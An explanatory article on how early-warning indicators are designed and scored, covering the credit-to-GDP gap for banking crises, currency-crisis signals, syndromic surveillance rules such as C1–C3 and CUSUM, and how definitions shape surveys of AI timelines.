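# Early-warning indicators for financial, health and technological risk: how they are designed, tested and used

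## What an early-warning indicator is

An early-warning indicator is a measurable quantity that tends to change before an event of concern, soon enough for someone to act. Central banks use such indicators to guard against banking crises, health departments to catch outbreaks, and technology forecasters to anticipate new capabilities. Almost anything that people record regularly can serve as an indicator, such as the debts of households and firms or the number of patients who arrive at a hospital with a fever. An indicator can be useful without causing the event, as long as the link between them holds. Heavy borrowing probably helps cause banking crises, whereas a rise in fever cases is only an early sign of an outbreak.

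A central bank that wants early warning of the next banking crisis has reason to watch credit, because crises tend to develop during financial booms, when lenders accept more risk, asset prices soar and borrowing surges. But credit also grows for harmless reasons, such as the development of a country's financial system, so economists compare it with the size of the economy and with its own past. The credit-to-GDP gap is the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and the long-run trend of that ratio. It grows when credit outpaces its trend for some time. If private credit stands at 160 per cent of GDP and the trend at 150 per cent, the gap is 10 percentage points.

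A gap of 10 points becomes a warning only once someone has chosen a threshold, the value at which an indicator counts as giving an alarm, and a warning window, the period before an event in which an alarm counts as correct. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018), a study from the Bank for International Settlements (an institution in Basel that serves central banks), uses a threshold of 9 percentage points and a warning window of three years.

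### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists classify data series by when they change relative to an event. A leading indicator changes before the event, a coincident indicator at about the same time, and a lagging indicator afterwards. For the central bank, the credit gap is a leading indicator of a crisis. A rush of depositors to withdraw their money is a coincident indicator, and the fall in output caused by the crisis, which appears later in the national accounts, is a lagging indicator.

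These labels describe how a series relates to a particular event, so the same series can have different labels for different events. Moore (1961), in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals and Recessions*, first published in 1950, showed that the index of industrial production moved roughly in step with general business, which makes it a coincident indicator of the business cycle. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, instead examined output as a possible advance sign of an attack on a country's currency. Moore also warned that at any given turn of the cycle, some of the series that typically lead are likely to lag.

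Coincident and lagging series are still useful. Moore wanted analysts to read all three groups together, because the later series confirm or qualify the evidence of the earlier ones and help people quickly recognise a turn that has already happened. But a warning has to come before the crisis, and early enough to act on. A series that turned reliably one week before every banking crisis would be a leading indicator, but it would leave the central bank almost no time to make the banks safer.

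### Vulnerability and dates

A wide credit gap gives the central bank grounds to think a crisis is more likely than usual, but not to predict when it will happen. Large debts, for example, leave borrowers exposed to a rise in interest rates, but the size of the debts does not determine when rates will rise. This is one reason Aldasoro and colleagues use a window of several years. In their view, such indicators may reveal a build-up of vulnerabilities, but nobody should expect them to pinpoint the timing of a crisis.

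The difference between predicting a crisis and identifying a vulnerable country matters when judging an indicator. Suppose the gap passes 9, stays above it for two years and then closes without a crisis. A central bank that had predicted a crisis was wrong, but one that had claimed only that the country was vulnerable may have been right, because a vulnerable country can avoid a crisis by luck. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper on warnings of currency crises, stressed that the aim is to find countries that need closer scrutiny, but called the difference between that and predicting a crisis "essentially a matter of semantics".

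The weaker claim is therefore more reasonable, but it also lets its defender explain away any alarm that isn't followed by a crisis. The warning window partly fixes this. Once the central bank commits to three years, it is claiming that crises begin more often in the three years after an alarm than in the three years after a reading that raises no alarm. A long record covering many countries can refute that claim, though one country avoiding a crisis after an alarm cannot.

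### Four outcomes

To keep such a record, the analyst checks whether the indicator was past its threshold in each period of the data and whether the event followed within the warning window. The two answers place each period in one of four cells, which Edison labels with letters as follows.

| | Event follows within the window | No event follows within the window |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A: hit | B: false alarm |
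| No alarm | C: miss | D: correct silence |

In the running example, a hit is a quarter when the gap was 9 or more and a banking crisis began within three years. If no crisis began in that time, the quarter is a false alarm. A miss is a quarter when the gap was below 9 but a crisis began within three years. The remaining quarters, with no alarm and no crisis within three years, are correct silences. They usually go unnoticed, but they have to be counted to tell whether false alarms are frequent or rare.

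The threshold determines which of the two rows each period falls in. If the central bank lowers it from 9 to 4, some misses become hits and some correct silences become false alarms. Raising it has the opposite effect. Unless the indicator is perfect, no threshold removes both kinds of error, so the choice depends on which error the central bank would rather make.

The window determines how periods are divided between the two columns, so a sensible warning can be counted as an error. Suppose the gap rises above 9 and stays there for the six years before a crisis. The alarms from the first three years count as false, even though they marked the boom that ended in the crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues note that an alarm can be false under their own method either because the imbalance corrected itself or because the alarm came too early. An alarm is also counted in cell B if a central bank responds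 to it by restraining lending and so prevents the crisis.

Cells A and C together give the base rate, which is how often the event, or the period before it, occurs in the population under watch. Edison's 25 years of monthly data make about 300 months. If a country had four currency crises in that time and the windows did not overlap, a 24-month window would place 96 of the 300 months in the run-up to a crisis, a base rate of 32 per cent. A three-year window would raise the figure to 144 months, or 48 per cent. The longer window makes it easier for an alarm to count as correct, even though the country's history is the same, so two indicators with different windows are hard to compare.

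A hit rate also depends on whether it counts months or crises. Suppose an alarm occurs in just one of the 24 months before a crisis. The hit rate is about 4 per cent if each month is counted separately, with one hit and 23 misses, but 100 per cent if the crisis is counted once. Aldasoro and colleagues count a crisis as correctly predicted if the indicator passes its threshold at any time in the 12 quarters beforehand. Edison reports figures of both kinds. Neither method is wrong, but readers need to know which one was used to interpret a hit rate.

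The most common misreading of these indicators also comes from ignoring base rates. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that "two thirds of crises came after an alarm" is a different statement from "after an alarm, the chance of a crisis is two thirds". The first divides A by the total of the left-hand column, and the second divides it by the total of the top row. When the event is rarer, a single alarm from an equally good indicator should cause less worry, as some invented counts show. Suppose the alarm is on in two thirds of the 96 months before a country's four crises (64 months) and in one third of the other 204 (68 months). Of the 132 months with an alarm, 48 per cent then precede a crisis. If the country has one crisis instead of four and the indicator is just as good, the alarm is on in 16 of the 24 months before the crisis and in 92 of the other 276, so only 15 per cent of the months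 with an alarm precede a crisis.

The table omits lead time, which is the time between a usable alarm and the event. The analyst fixes the warning window in advance, but lead time varies from one crisis to the next. An alarm in the last month of the window counts as a hit even though it gives almost no lead time. An alarm is usable only once the data behind it are available, and figures on credit and GDP take time to collect. If the gap passes 9 in March but the central bank doesn't see the March figures until July, the lead time runs from July. The remaining time may still be too short to act. Aldasoro and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, one could leave out the final year before a crisis, because by then it is too late for major preventive steps.

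### Where the method came from

The systematic search for leading indicators began with an attempt to anticipate an economic recovery. In December 1937, during a sharp business contraction in the United States, a public agency asked the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research institute, which statistics were most likely to show that the contraction was nearing its end. In *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, Mitchell and Burns (1938) examined 487 monthly and quarterly series on the American economy and kept 71 whose timing had been tolerably consistent at past business revivals. According to Moore, a closer screening left the 21 they trusted most.

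Mitchell and Burns had to date each revival before they could identify which series turned early. A revival spreads through production, employment, prices and credit over a year or more, so they began with the opinions of contemporary observers in the trade and financial press, compared these with the turning points of many series, and revised their dates accordingly. They also described their ideal indicator. It would cover half a century or longer and lead every revival by the same interval, preferably six months. It would move smoothly, so that every change of direction was meaningful, and its swings would be large enough to recognise and to give some idea of the size of the coming change. It would also be related closely enough to general business to justify confidence that the past pattern would continue. No series had all these traits, so they advised readers to consult many series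 at once and use judgement, and they declined to call their list a "forecasting" machine.

Kaminsky and colleagues replaced part of that judgement with a rule. They studied currency crises, in which an attack on a country's currency ends in a steep fall in its value, a heavy loss of the central bank's foreign reserves, or both. When an indicator passes its threshold, their system signals that a crisis may follow within 24 months. According to Edison, who rebuilt the system, it follows each variable separately, country by country, in monthly data for twenty countries. Each threshold is a percentile of the country's own history, such as the lowest tenth of all its recorded changes in reserves. The percentile is the same for every country, but the loss of reserves that triggers a signal differs from one to another. Edison calls the 24-month window somewhat arbitrary, but because the rule was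 explicit, other economists could apply it to crises it had not been built on, as they soon did with the Asian crises of 1997 and 1998.

In public health the interval is days rather than years. The attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed drew attention to a danger particular to biological weapons. *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that it may not be clear an attack has taken place until people start to fall ill. Laboratory confirmation takes longer still. Syndromic surveillance was an attempt to regain some of that time. *Implementing Syndromic Surveillance* (Mandl, Overhage and colleagues, 2004) defines it by its use of health indicators that are visible before doctors confirm a diagnosis.

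The data came from daily records of ordinary medical care. According to *Monitoring the Impact of Influenza by Age*, from mid-November 2001 hospitals in New York City sent in daily lists of emergency department patients' complaints, which the city grouped by key words into syndromes such as "respiratory" and "fever/flu". *Use of Automated Ambulatory-Care Encounter Records for Detection of Acute Illness Clusters* (Lazarus, Kleinman and colleagues, 2002) described a system in eastern Massachusetts that sorted outpatient visits and telephone calls into syndromes within 24 hours. The system then estimated the probability of seeing at least as many new cases by chance.

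A central bank can see a wide credit gap before a crisis has begun, and the crisis may never come, whereas by the time fevers rise in the emergency departments, the infections have already happened. The rise in fevers comes before the diagnosis and, with luck, before most of the harm, but not before the outbreak. Whether it counts as a leading or coincident indicator depends on whether the health department defines the event as the outbreak, the diagnosis or the harm.

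### The order of the work

The same six steps recur in finance, health and technology. For the central bank they run as follows.

1. Define the event. The bank has to say what counts as a banking crisis and when each past crisis began, since every later count depends on those dates.
2. Measure something that ought to change beforehand, using only figures that would have been available at the time.
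3. Set an alarm, which means choosing both a threshold and a warning window.
4. Score the alarm against the past. This starts with the four cells of the table, from which analysts calculate a few summary ratios.
5. Test it on crises that played no part in the choice of indicator or threshold. A rule that fits the crises it came from may owe the fit to chance.
6. Act. The bank should decide before the alarm goes off whether it will lead to a closer inspection of lenders' books, a demand that they hold more capital, or nothing yet.

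## Defining the event and choosing what to measure

Economists need rules for deciding which episodes count as banking crises, because banks also fail in ordinary years, governments rescue some of them quietly, and trouble at one lender can take years to reach others.

### Dating a banking crisis

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, Laeven and Valencia (2026) count 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. To qualify, an episode must involve both significant distress in the banking system, such as runs, losses or closures, and significant intervention by the authorities in response. The crisis starts in the first year in which both conditions hold.

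"Significant" could mean almost anything, so they attach numbers to it. Very heavy losses are enough on their own: bad loans above 20 per cent of all loans, closures of banks with at least 20 per cent of the system's assets, or public restructuring costs above 5 per cent of GDP. In other cases they look for at least three of these six measures:

- a freeze on deposits or a compulsory bank holiday
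- significant nationalisations
- restructuring costs to the state of at least 3 per cent of GDP
- emergency lending to banks of at least 5 per cent of deposits and foreign liabilities
- significant state guarantees of what banks owe
- purchases of banks' assets worth at least 5 per cent of GDP

Laeven and Valencia acknowledge that these thresholds rest on judgement. Credit Suisse held 14.2 per cent of Swiss banking assets when it failed in March 2023, and the Swiss National Bank provided 168 billion francs of emergency support, about a fifth of the country's GDP. Laeven and Valencia nevertheless leave the episode out. The support came to 4.5 per cent of the banking system's liabilities, just under their 5 per cent mark, and the state guaranteed part of the takeover but spent nothing on restructuring. Even passing the 5 per cent mark would have supplied only one of the three measures required.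 They do, however, list Switzerland in 2008 as a borderline case, with peak support of 4.6 per cent.

*Banking Crises* (Danielsson, 2026) contrasts this list with the older, broader one of the economists Reinhart and Rogoff, who also count the failure or large bailout of a single major bank. By their standard, Switzerland had a crisis in 2023, so a Swiss alarm in 2021 would count as a hit under the broader definition but a false alarm under the narrower one.

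Aldasoro and colleagues date their European crises from another list, which the European Central Bank (ECB) compiled with the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. Lo Duca, Koban and colleagues (2017) describe this list in *A new database for financial crises in European countries*. According to the ECB abstract, they identify crises in two steps, combining an index of financial stress with the judgement of national and European authorities, and they want precise dates because analysts will use them to calibrate models.

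The two lists differ on the United Kingdom. The IMF paper has one British crisis since 1970, in 2007, while the European list has two, in 1991 and 2007. Aldasoro and colleagues find that the British credit gap passed 9 in the three years before both 1991 and 2007, so the indicator has a hit rate of 100 per cent on the European list. On the IMF list, the hit rate is also 100 per cent, but the alarms before 1991 count as false alarms. A threshold above 11.5 misses the 2007 crisis, which lowers the hit rate to 50 per cent on the European list and to zero on the IMF list.

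Analysts may agree that a crisis happened but disagree about when it began. Laeven and Valencia date Ghana's most recent crisis to 2015 in two of their tables and to 2017 in a third, and their start years for Angola and the Republic of the Congo also differ by a year across tables. With a three-year warning window, Ghana's run-up covers 2012 to 2014 if the crisis began in 2015 and 2014 to 2016 if it began in 2017, so the two windows share only one year.

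Scoring an indicator against more than one list of crisis dates takes little extra work, and a result that depends on a single list is probably too fragile to guide policy. *Predicting vulnerabilities in the EU banking sector* (Behn, Detken and colleagues, 2016) took its main dates from a European central-bank database that pools several published lists. It then re-estimated its model with the dates of Reinhart and Rogoff, and again with an earlier edition of the IMF list.

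### What analysts leave out of the count

Analysts usually remove some crises from the list they choose. Aldasoro and colleagues drop those tied to the transition from communism to a market economy, and those that countries imported from abroad. Their indicators measure domestic financial booms, but a bank's losses on foreign assets can cause trouble in a country that never had a boom. They treat the Swiss crisis of 2008 as imported.

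Dropping imported crises nearly always raises the hit rate. Suppose a data set contains 30 crises, six of them imported, and the gap gave an alarm before 20 of the 24 home-grown crises and one of the imported ones. The hit rate is 83 per cent without the imported crises and 70 per cent with them. The higher figure is a fair test of the theory that booms lead to crises. But a central bank can't know in advance where its next crisis will come from, so the lower figure is a better guide to how often it will get a warning before a crisis.

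The gap between the two figures may be large outside rich countries. Laeven and Valencia added 13 episodes in their latest update, three of them borderline, and trace most to shocks outside the financial sector. The fall in oil prices from late 2014, for example, hit Angola, Azerbaijan and Chad, among others. There is no particular reason to expect domestic credit to surge before oil prices fall.

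Analysts also remove the quarters during and just after a crisis. Behn and colleagues omit every crisis quarter and the six that follow. A warning is useless by then, and the economy's abnormal behavior would distort any comparison between calm times and the approach to a crisis.

The effect on the score depends on the indicator. Behn and colleagues show that the credit gap, on average, starts to fall only about a year into a crisis, because the ratio declines only when credit shrinks faster than GDP. Credit growth peaks about two years before the crisis and is clearly falling by the final year before it. Suppose two indicators each give an alarm in 40 of 200 calm quarters, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. The analyst then adds 60 post-crisis quarters. If the first indicator is still past its threshold in all 60, its false-alarm rate rises to 38 per cent, while the second indicator's rate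 falls to 15 per cent if it has dropped below its threshold. These changes don't reflect how well either indicator warns of a crisis.

Instead of the crisis itself, Behn and colleagues' model predicts a "vulnerable state", which they define as the period from twelve to seven quarters before a crisis. They chose this period to suit a capital requirement that regulators can raise in good times. EU law gives banks twelve months' notice of an increase, and regulators also need some time to decide on one. Behn and colleagues treat all other quarters as normal, so they count an alarm four quarters before a crisis as false, while Aldasoro and colleagues would count it as a hit.

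### Outbreaks

Epidemiologists usually define an outbreak as more cases of a disease than expected in a given place and period. The threshold therefore depends on the season and the disease. Forty cases of influenza in a week may be normal for a town in January and an outbreak in July, while a single case of smallpox would be an outbreak anywhere. The IMF list, by contrast, applies the same 5 per cent threshold for emergency lending to every country, although that lending must also have more than doubled from its pre-crisis level.

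The moving threshold makes a warning system harder to test. Suppose a health department sets an alarm to go off when fever visits exceed their expected number, and also dates past outbreaks by looking for weeks with too many fever visits. The alarm will score very well because the department is using the same data to trigger the alarm and to date the outbreaks. To test the alarm properly, it needs outbreak dates from another source, such as laboratory results or deaths.

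Banking has a milder version of this difficulty, because crisis dates depend partly on what governments did. Laeven and Valencia say early intervention kept the runs in the American bank failures of 2023 from becoming systemic, and they record no crisis. An indicator that had correctly shown those banks' weakness would not be counted as a success.

### Events that have not happened

Advanced AI has no agreed past events that researchers can date, so forecasts depend heavily on how the event is defined. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 about two similar-sounding milestones. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do the same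 for every occupation. The pooled forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116.

The 69-year gap between those dates is hard to explain. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They note that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons and the job likely to be automated last, which may have led people to think about the jobs that are hardest to automate.

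Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. The same researchers gave some respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave others a year and asked for the probability. For the question about tasks, forecasts reached a 50 per cent probability after 17 years with the first wording and 34 years with the second.

A later survey in the same series, published in September 2026, gave earlier dates for both questions but still left a wide gap between them. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports the survey's 50 per cent dates as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. The date for tasks became five years earlier after a year of rapid progress in AI, whereas asking about occupations instead of tasks made the date 56 years later. Portfolio also reports that the 1,580 researchers in the analysis answered in December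 2024, almost two years before the results were published, that about one in ten of those invited replied, and that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

People who repeat these dates often leave out the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that writers have reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations, and proposes a single estimate that combines them. This would make selective quotation harder, but readers still wouldn't know which event to watch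 for.

A looser definition can put the event in the past. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article from the Romanian outlet Playtech, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3 per cent said that artificial general intelligence already exists. The poll defined it as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is too small to show much about the field, but if those respondents are right, it is too late to give early warning of the event as the poll defined it.

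Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates. A definition that outsiders can check would not settle every dispute, but it lets them find out who was right. Some of the 39 narrower milestones in the 2023 survey, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch, come closer to being checkable. Even there, Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to do it and succeed within a year, and outsiders can rarely observe whether that is true. A public demonstration that passes a stated test would be easier to date.

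### Candidates from theory

Once analysts have defined an event, one way to choose what to measure is to ask how the event comes about. For credit booms, theory points first to total credit, but there are other candidates. Rising house prices let people borrow more against their homes, and the new loans push prices up further, so property prices are worth comparing with their trend. A boom also eventually raises the debt service ratio, the share of income that goes on interest and repayments. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that this ratio could be a better indicator than the credit gap when debt builds up slowly, because it also reflects interest rates. Foreign lending is another candidate, since domestic banks often lend out money they have borrowed abroad.

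Kaminsky and colleagues chose their 15 variables for currency crises with similar reasoning. They included foreign reserves, exports and the real exchange rate because a central bank needs reserves to defend an exchange rate, and it loses them when the currency is overvalued and exports weaken. They also included output, share prices and the ratio of domestic credit to GDP because a central bank is less willing to defend its currency with high interest rates when the economy is weak or the banks are fragile.

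Theory also lets analysts predict, before they look at the data, which way an indicator should move. If a search found that crises tend to follow unusually low debt service, an economist who believes credit booms lead to crises would suspect a coincidence.

But a theory can lead researchers to look too narrowly. Most work on credit booms concerns domestic credit, yet Behn and colleagues found that global credit growth strongly predicted vulnerability in 23 European countries, and that the domestic credit-to-GDP measure had a smaller effect. This finding needs some caution, because their data include the 2008 crisis and a global variable has the same value for every country in a given quarter. One worldwide boom and crash can therefore look like many separate successful predictions.

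Theory rarely determines the exact measure either. Aldasoro and colleagues thought that net cross-border lending, which subtracts what a country lends abroad, would better capture the credit that stays at home, but they used the gross figure because it performed better. They also tried exchange rates and current account balances, and left them out because they performed worse. For household credit, they compared growth rates with the gap and found no significant difference. These comparisons are sensible and openly reported, but together they amount to a small search through the data.

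### Candidates from a search

Mitchell and Burns searched on a much larger scale in the 1930s, examining 487 economic series. A search like this can find an indicator nobody would have thought of, but it will also find series that matched past events by accident. The number of these accidental matches is easy to estimate.

Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 series that have no connection with banking crises. In a test at the 5 per cent level, a series passes if an unrelated series would fit the past at least that well no more than 5 per cent of the time. About 50 of the 1,000 will pass by chance. If the series are independent of one another, the number will usually fall between 36 and 64.

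If the analyst also tests 20 genuine indicators and the test detects 80 per cent of them, 66 series will pass, of which 16 are genuine and 50 are worthless. About three quarters of the discoveries are therefore false, even though the test has a 5 per cent error rate. Ignoring the base rate is misleading here, as it is when interpreting an alarm.

One remedy is to make the test stricter as the search gets larger. If the analyst divides 5 per cent by 1,000 and accepts only results that chance would produce once in 20,000 tries, the chance that any worthless series passes is only about 5 per cent. Many genuine indicators will also fail, especially when the data contain few crises. Another remedy is to test the 66 series that passed on crises not used in the search. Only two or three of the worthless series should pass again, along with about 13 of the genuine ones.

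An indicator is also more likely to look reliable by chance when there are few crises to test it on. Researchers can easily test more series, but they cannot increase the number of past crises. Suppose they test 1,000 series with no predictive value, each of which is high half the time. Each has a one in 16 chance of being high before all four of a country's crises, so about 60 will have a perfect record. With ten crises, the chance falls to one in 1,024, and only about one series will.

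The risk of finding a false indicator depends on how many series the analyst tried, which may be far more than the published paper includes. Someone who tries 20 worthless series has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes a 5 per cent test, and a reader who sees only that one cannot tell that it passed by chance. The risk is greatest in large automated searches, as Google found after choosing search terms for Flu Trends because they fitted past influenza data.

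### Candidates from lists of steps

Intelligence services have too few past attacks to search for warning signs, since a country may have faced one surprise attack in living memory, or none. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), the American intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo explained that analysts instead list in advance the steps an adversary would have to take, or would probably take, before attacking, such as calling up reservists, moving fuel and ammunition forward, and preparing field hospitals. They then watch for those steps. Grabo calls a step on the list an indicator and uses "indication" for evidence that an adversary is taking it.

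The method needs no record of past attacks, so people who study advanced AI have tried something similar, using expert maps of what might lead to it. But the list of steps can be no better than the analysts' understanding of the process, and many of the steps also have innocent explanations. An army calls up reservists for exercises as well as invasions, and a government that knows what its rivals are watching can hold exercises until they stop paying attention.

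In *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010), former CIA officers Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson say that a good indicator should be observable, valid, reliable, stable and diagnostic. These criteria apply equally well to statistics. The credit-to-GDP gap is a reasonably good candidate. Laeven and Valencia identified crises by searching IMF reports for about 250 words and expressions associated with banking stress, then reading further to decide whether a crisis had taken place. A count of those terms would be a bad early-warning indicator for a central bank.

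| Criterion | Credit-to-GDP gap | Count of crisis words in IMF reports |
|---|---|---|
| Observable: can analysts collect it regularly and in time? | Yes, every quarter, after a delay | Partly; the reports are public, but the main one for each country is usually annual |
| Valid: does it track the process that leads to the event? | Yes; it measures the lending boom | Weakly; economists write most about bank stress once they can see it |
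| Reliable: would two people get the same figure? | Yes, if they calculate the trend in the same way | Yes, if they use the same list of words |
| Stable: does it mean the same thing from year to year? | Mostly; many countries have comparable data from 1980 | No; the length, format and vocabulary of the reports change |
| Diagnostic: is it uncommon when no event is coming? | Moderately; credit can also outpace its trend for harmless reasons | No; the same words appear in accounts of old crises, reforms and neighbouring countries |

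The gap is weakest on diagnosis. The word count does well only on reliability, which is not much use by itself, because two people can agree exactly on a number that gives no warning. It suits Laeven and Valencia's purpose, since a false lead only means some extra reading for them.

The criteria still leave room for disagreement, for example about house prices. Aldasoro and colleagues want an indicator whose signal doesn't weaken as the crisis approaches. House prices fail this test because their growth tends to slow beforehand, and an official who sees the slowdown can't tell whether a crisis is near or the boom is ending safely. Behn and colleagues see the same pattern as an advantage. In their data, house-price growth peaks about three years before a crisis, earlier than the other domestic series they compare, which leaves time to raise banks' capital. That timing is useful, but Behn and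 colleagues could find each peak by looking back from a known crisis, whereas an official would have to recognise it while prices were still rising.

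## Turning a data series into an alarm

A single reading means little unless analysts know what is normal for that country or season. They therefore estimate the normal level of the series, which is the hardest step, then measure how far the latest figure is from it and decide how large a difference should count as an alarm.

### Building the credit gap

For the credit-to-GDP gap, the normal level is the long-run trend of the ratio. Economists estimate it with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard way to draw a smooth curve through a jagged series. The filter picks the trend that makes this total as small as possible:

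sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

The total grows when the trend moves away from the data or bends. The smoothing parameter λ (lambda) sets the penalty for bending. If λ were zero, the trend would follow every movement of the ratio and the gap would always be zero, while a very large λ would make the trend a straight line.

The usual λ for credit is 400,000, which makes the trend very stiff. If the trend's slope changes by 0.01 percentage points from one quarter to the next, the penalty is 0.01² × 400,000, or 40. A gap of 6.3 percentage points between the ratio and the trend in one quarter would add the same amount to the total. With a λ of 1,600, the usual value for business cycles, the same change in slope adds only as much as a gap of 0.4 points. A trend that flexible would soon turn upwards with a credit boom, and the gap would stay small.

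The value of 400,000 is based on the length of credit cycles, which Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, put at about four times that of business cycles. If λ rises with the fourth power of that ratio, as in a standard rule for adapting the filter to data of different frequencies, it should be 4⁴ (256) times 1,600, or about 410,000. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis also report that 400,000 gave the best warnings of past crises.

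The filter must also be one-sided, so that the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter. To find the gap at the end of 1988, an analyst runs the filter on data up to then and keeps the last point of the trend. For the next quarter's gap, the analyst adds that quarter's data and runs the filter again. If the filter were run once over the whole series, the trend for 1988 would depend on data from the 1990s. A collapse in credit after a crisis would then lower the trend for the boom years before it, and the gap before the crisis would look wider than it could have looked to officials at the time.

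One weakness of the one-sided trend is that its estimate for a given quarter can change considerably once later figures arrive. But Drehmann and Tsatsaronis find that a gap calculated with future data gives better warnings only in the last year before a crisis, and much worse ones at the longer horizons that matter for policy.

Estimating a trend also requires enough past data. When Drehmann and Tsatsaronis dropped the first five years of each country's data and recalculated the gap, it sometimes took 20 years to match the original completely, although the two versions warned of crises equally well. The usual rule is to wait for at least ten years of data before using the gap. Even then, a series that starts near the top or bottom of a credit cycle needs care, because the trend will be too high or too low for a long time. This happened in the transition economies in the 1990s.

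### Making one threshold work for many countries

Most countries have had no more than two banking crises in the period with good data, too few to work out a threshold for each country separately. Analysts therefore pool the countries, so they need a reading to mean roughly the same thing everywhere. Subtracting each country's own trend partly achieves this, and Aldasoro and colleagues then apply the threshold of 9 percentage points to every country. But 9 points is a much larger departure from normal where credit is usually 40 per cent of GDP than where it is usually 200 per cent.

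Percentile thresholds, which Kaminsky and colleagues used for currency crises, allow for differences in volatility between countries by ranking each reading against the country's own history. Suppose the alarm is set to go off in the worst tenth of months, which means reserve losses above 3 per cent in a country with steady reserves and above 12 per cent in one with volatile reserves. A loss of 5 per cent then sets off the alarm in the steady country but not in the volatile one. Analysts need to choose only the percentile, and they can base that choice on crises in all the countries.

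The drawback is that a threshold at the worst tenth gives an alarm in a tenth of all months in every country, even one that has never had a crisis. Like the trend, the percentile has to be calculated from past data only, because an official in 1985 could not have used figures from the 1990s to set the threshold.

Either kind of threshold turns a gradual build-up into a yes-or-no signal. A credit gap of 9.1 triggers an alarm while one of 8.9 does not, yet Aldasoro and colleagues say that the best threshold can shift by a few points with the details of the calculation. They therefore add a lower, "amber" threshold of 4, low enough to catch at least 90 per cent of past crises.

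### Moving baselines

Health departments often have to start monitoring before they have a long record of past counts. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) reports that most methods before 2001 needed at least five years of such counts. The anthrax letters created a demand for rules that departments could use almost at once. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) offered three, C1, C2 and C3, in its Early Aberration Reporting System.

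C1 compares today's count with the counts from the previous seven days. Suppose an emergency department saw 12, 8, 14, 10, 5, 9 and 12 fever patients over the past week. The mean is 10, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the counts vary around the mean, is 3. C1 is today's count minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, and a value above 3 triggers an alarm. In this example, more than 19 patients today would trigger one.

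C2 works the same way but skips the two most recent days, so its baseline runs from nine days ago to three days ago. C3 takes the C2 values for today and the two days before, subtracts 1 from each, ignores any negative results and adds up the rest. It gives an alarm when the total is above 2. If C2 is 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7 on three consecutive days, C3 is 2.4 and gives an alarm, although none of the three values is close to the C2 limit.

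A one-week baseline allows only partly for differences between weekdays. Hutwagner and colleagues argue that it allows for daily variation because it contains one of each weekday, and for the season because all its days fall in the same part of the year. But if Mondays are always busy, every Monday will stand out against the mean of the week before. The busy Monday also raises the standard deviation, which makes a real increase on a quieter day harder to detect.

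Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, report that the CDC changed C2 in its national BioSense system to use separate baselines for weekdays and weekends. New York City tried the same change, but it made little difference to the city's forecasts, according to *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*. The city instead adjusted for the total number of emergency visits and raised the smallest standard deviation the rule could use from 0.2 to 1. This minimum matters for rare complaints. After a week with no cases, a single patient puts the count five standard deviations above the mean if the minimum is 0.2, which is enough for an alarm. With a minimum of 1, it takes three patients.

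A short baseline can also help when a long record exists but has become misleading. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted Brazil's records of primary care visits, so the system in *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* applied C1 and C2 to weekly counts with baselines of 8 and 12 weeks.

### Adding up small increases

C1 and C2 test each day separately, so several moderately high days in a row may never trigger an alarm. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the daily excesses. It comes from industrial quality control, where a machine that drifts slightly out of adjustment may produce no single item bad enough to reject.

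Take the same department, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and hold both fixed. Each day the analyst calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the mean, and updates a running total, S:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + z − 0.5)

The alarm threshold is 4, and S starts at zero.

| Day | Patients | z | z − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0 |
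| 2 | 14 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 16 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 17 | 2.33 | 1.83 | 5.33 |

The alarm comes on day five, although no single day exceeds the three-deviation limit of 19. Because S cannot fall below zero, a long run of quiet days does not offset a later rise.

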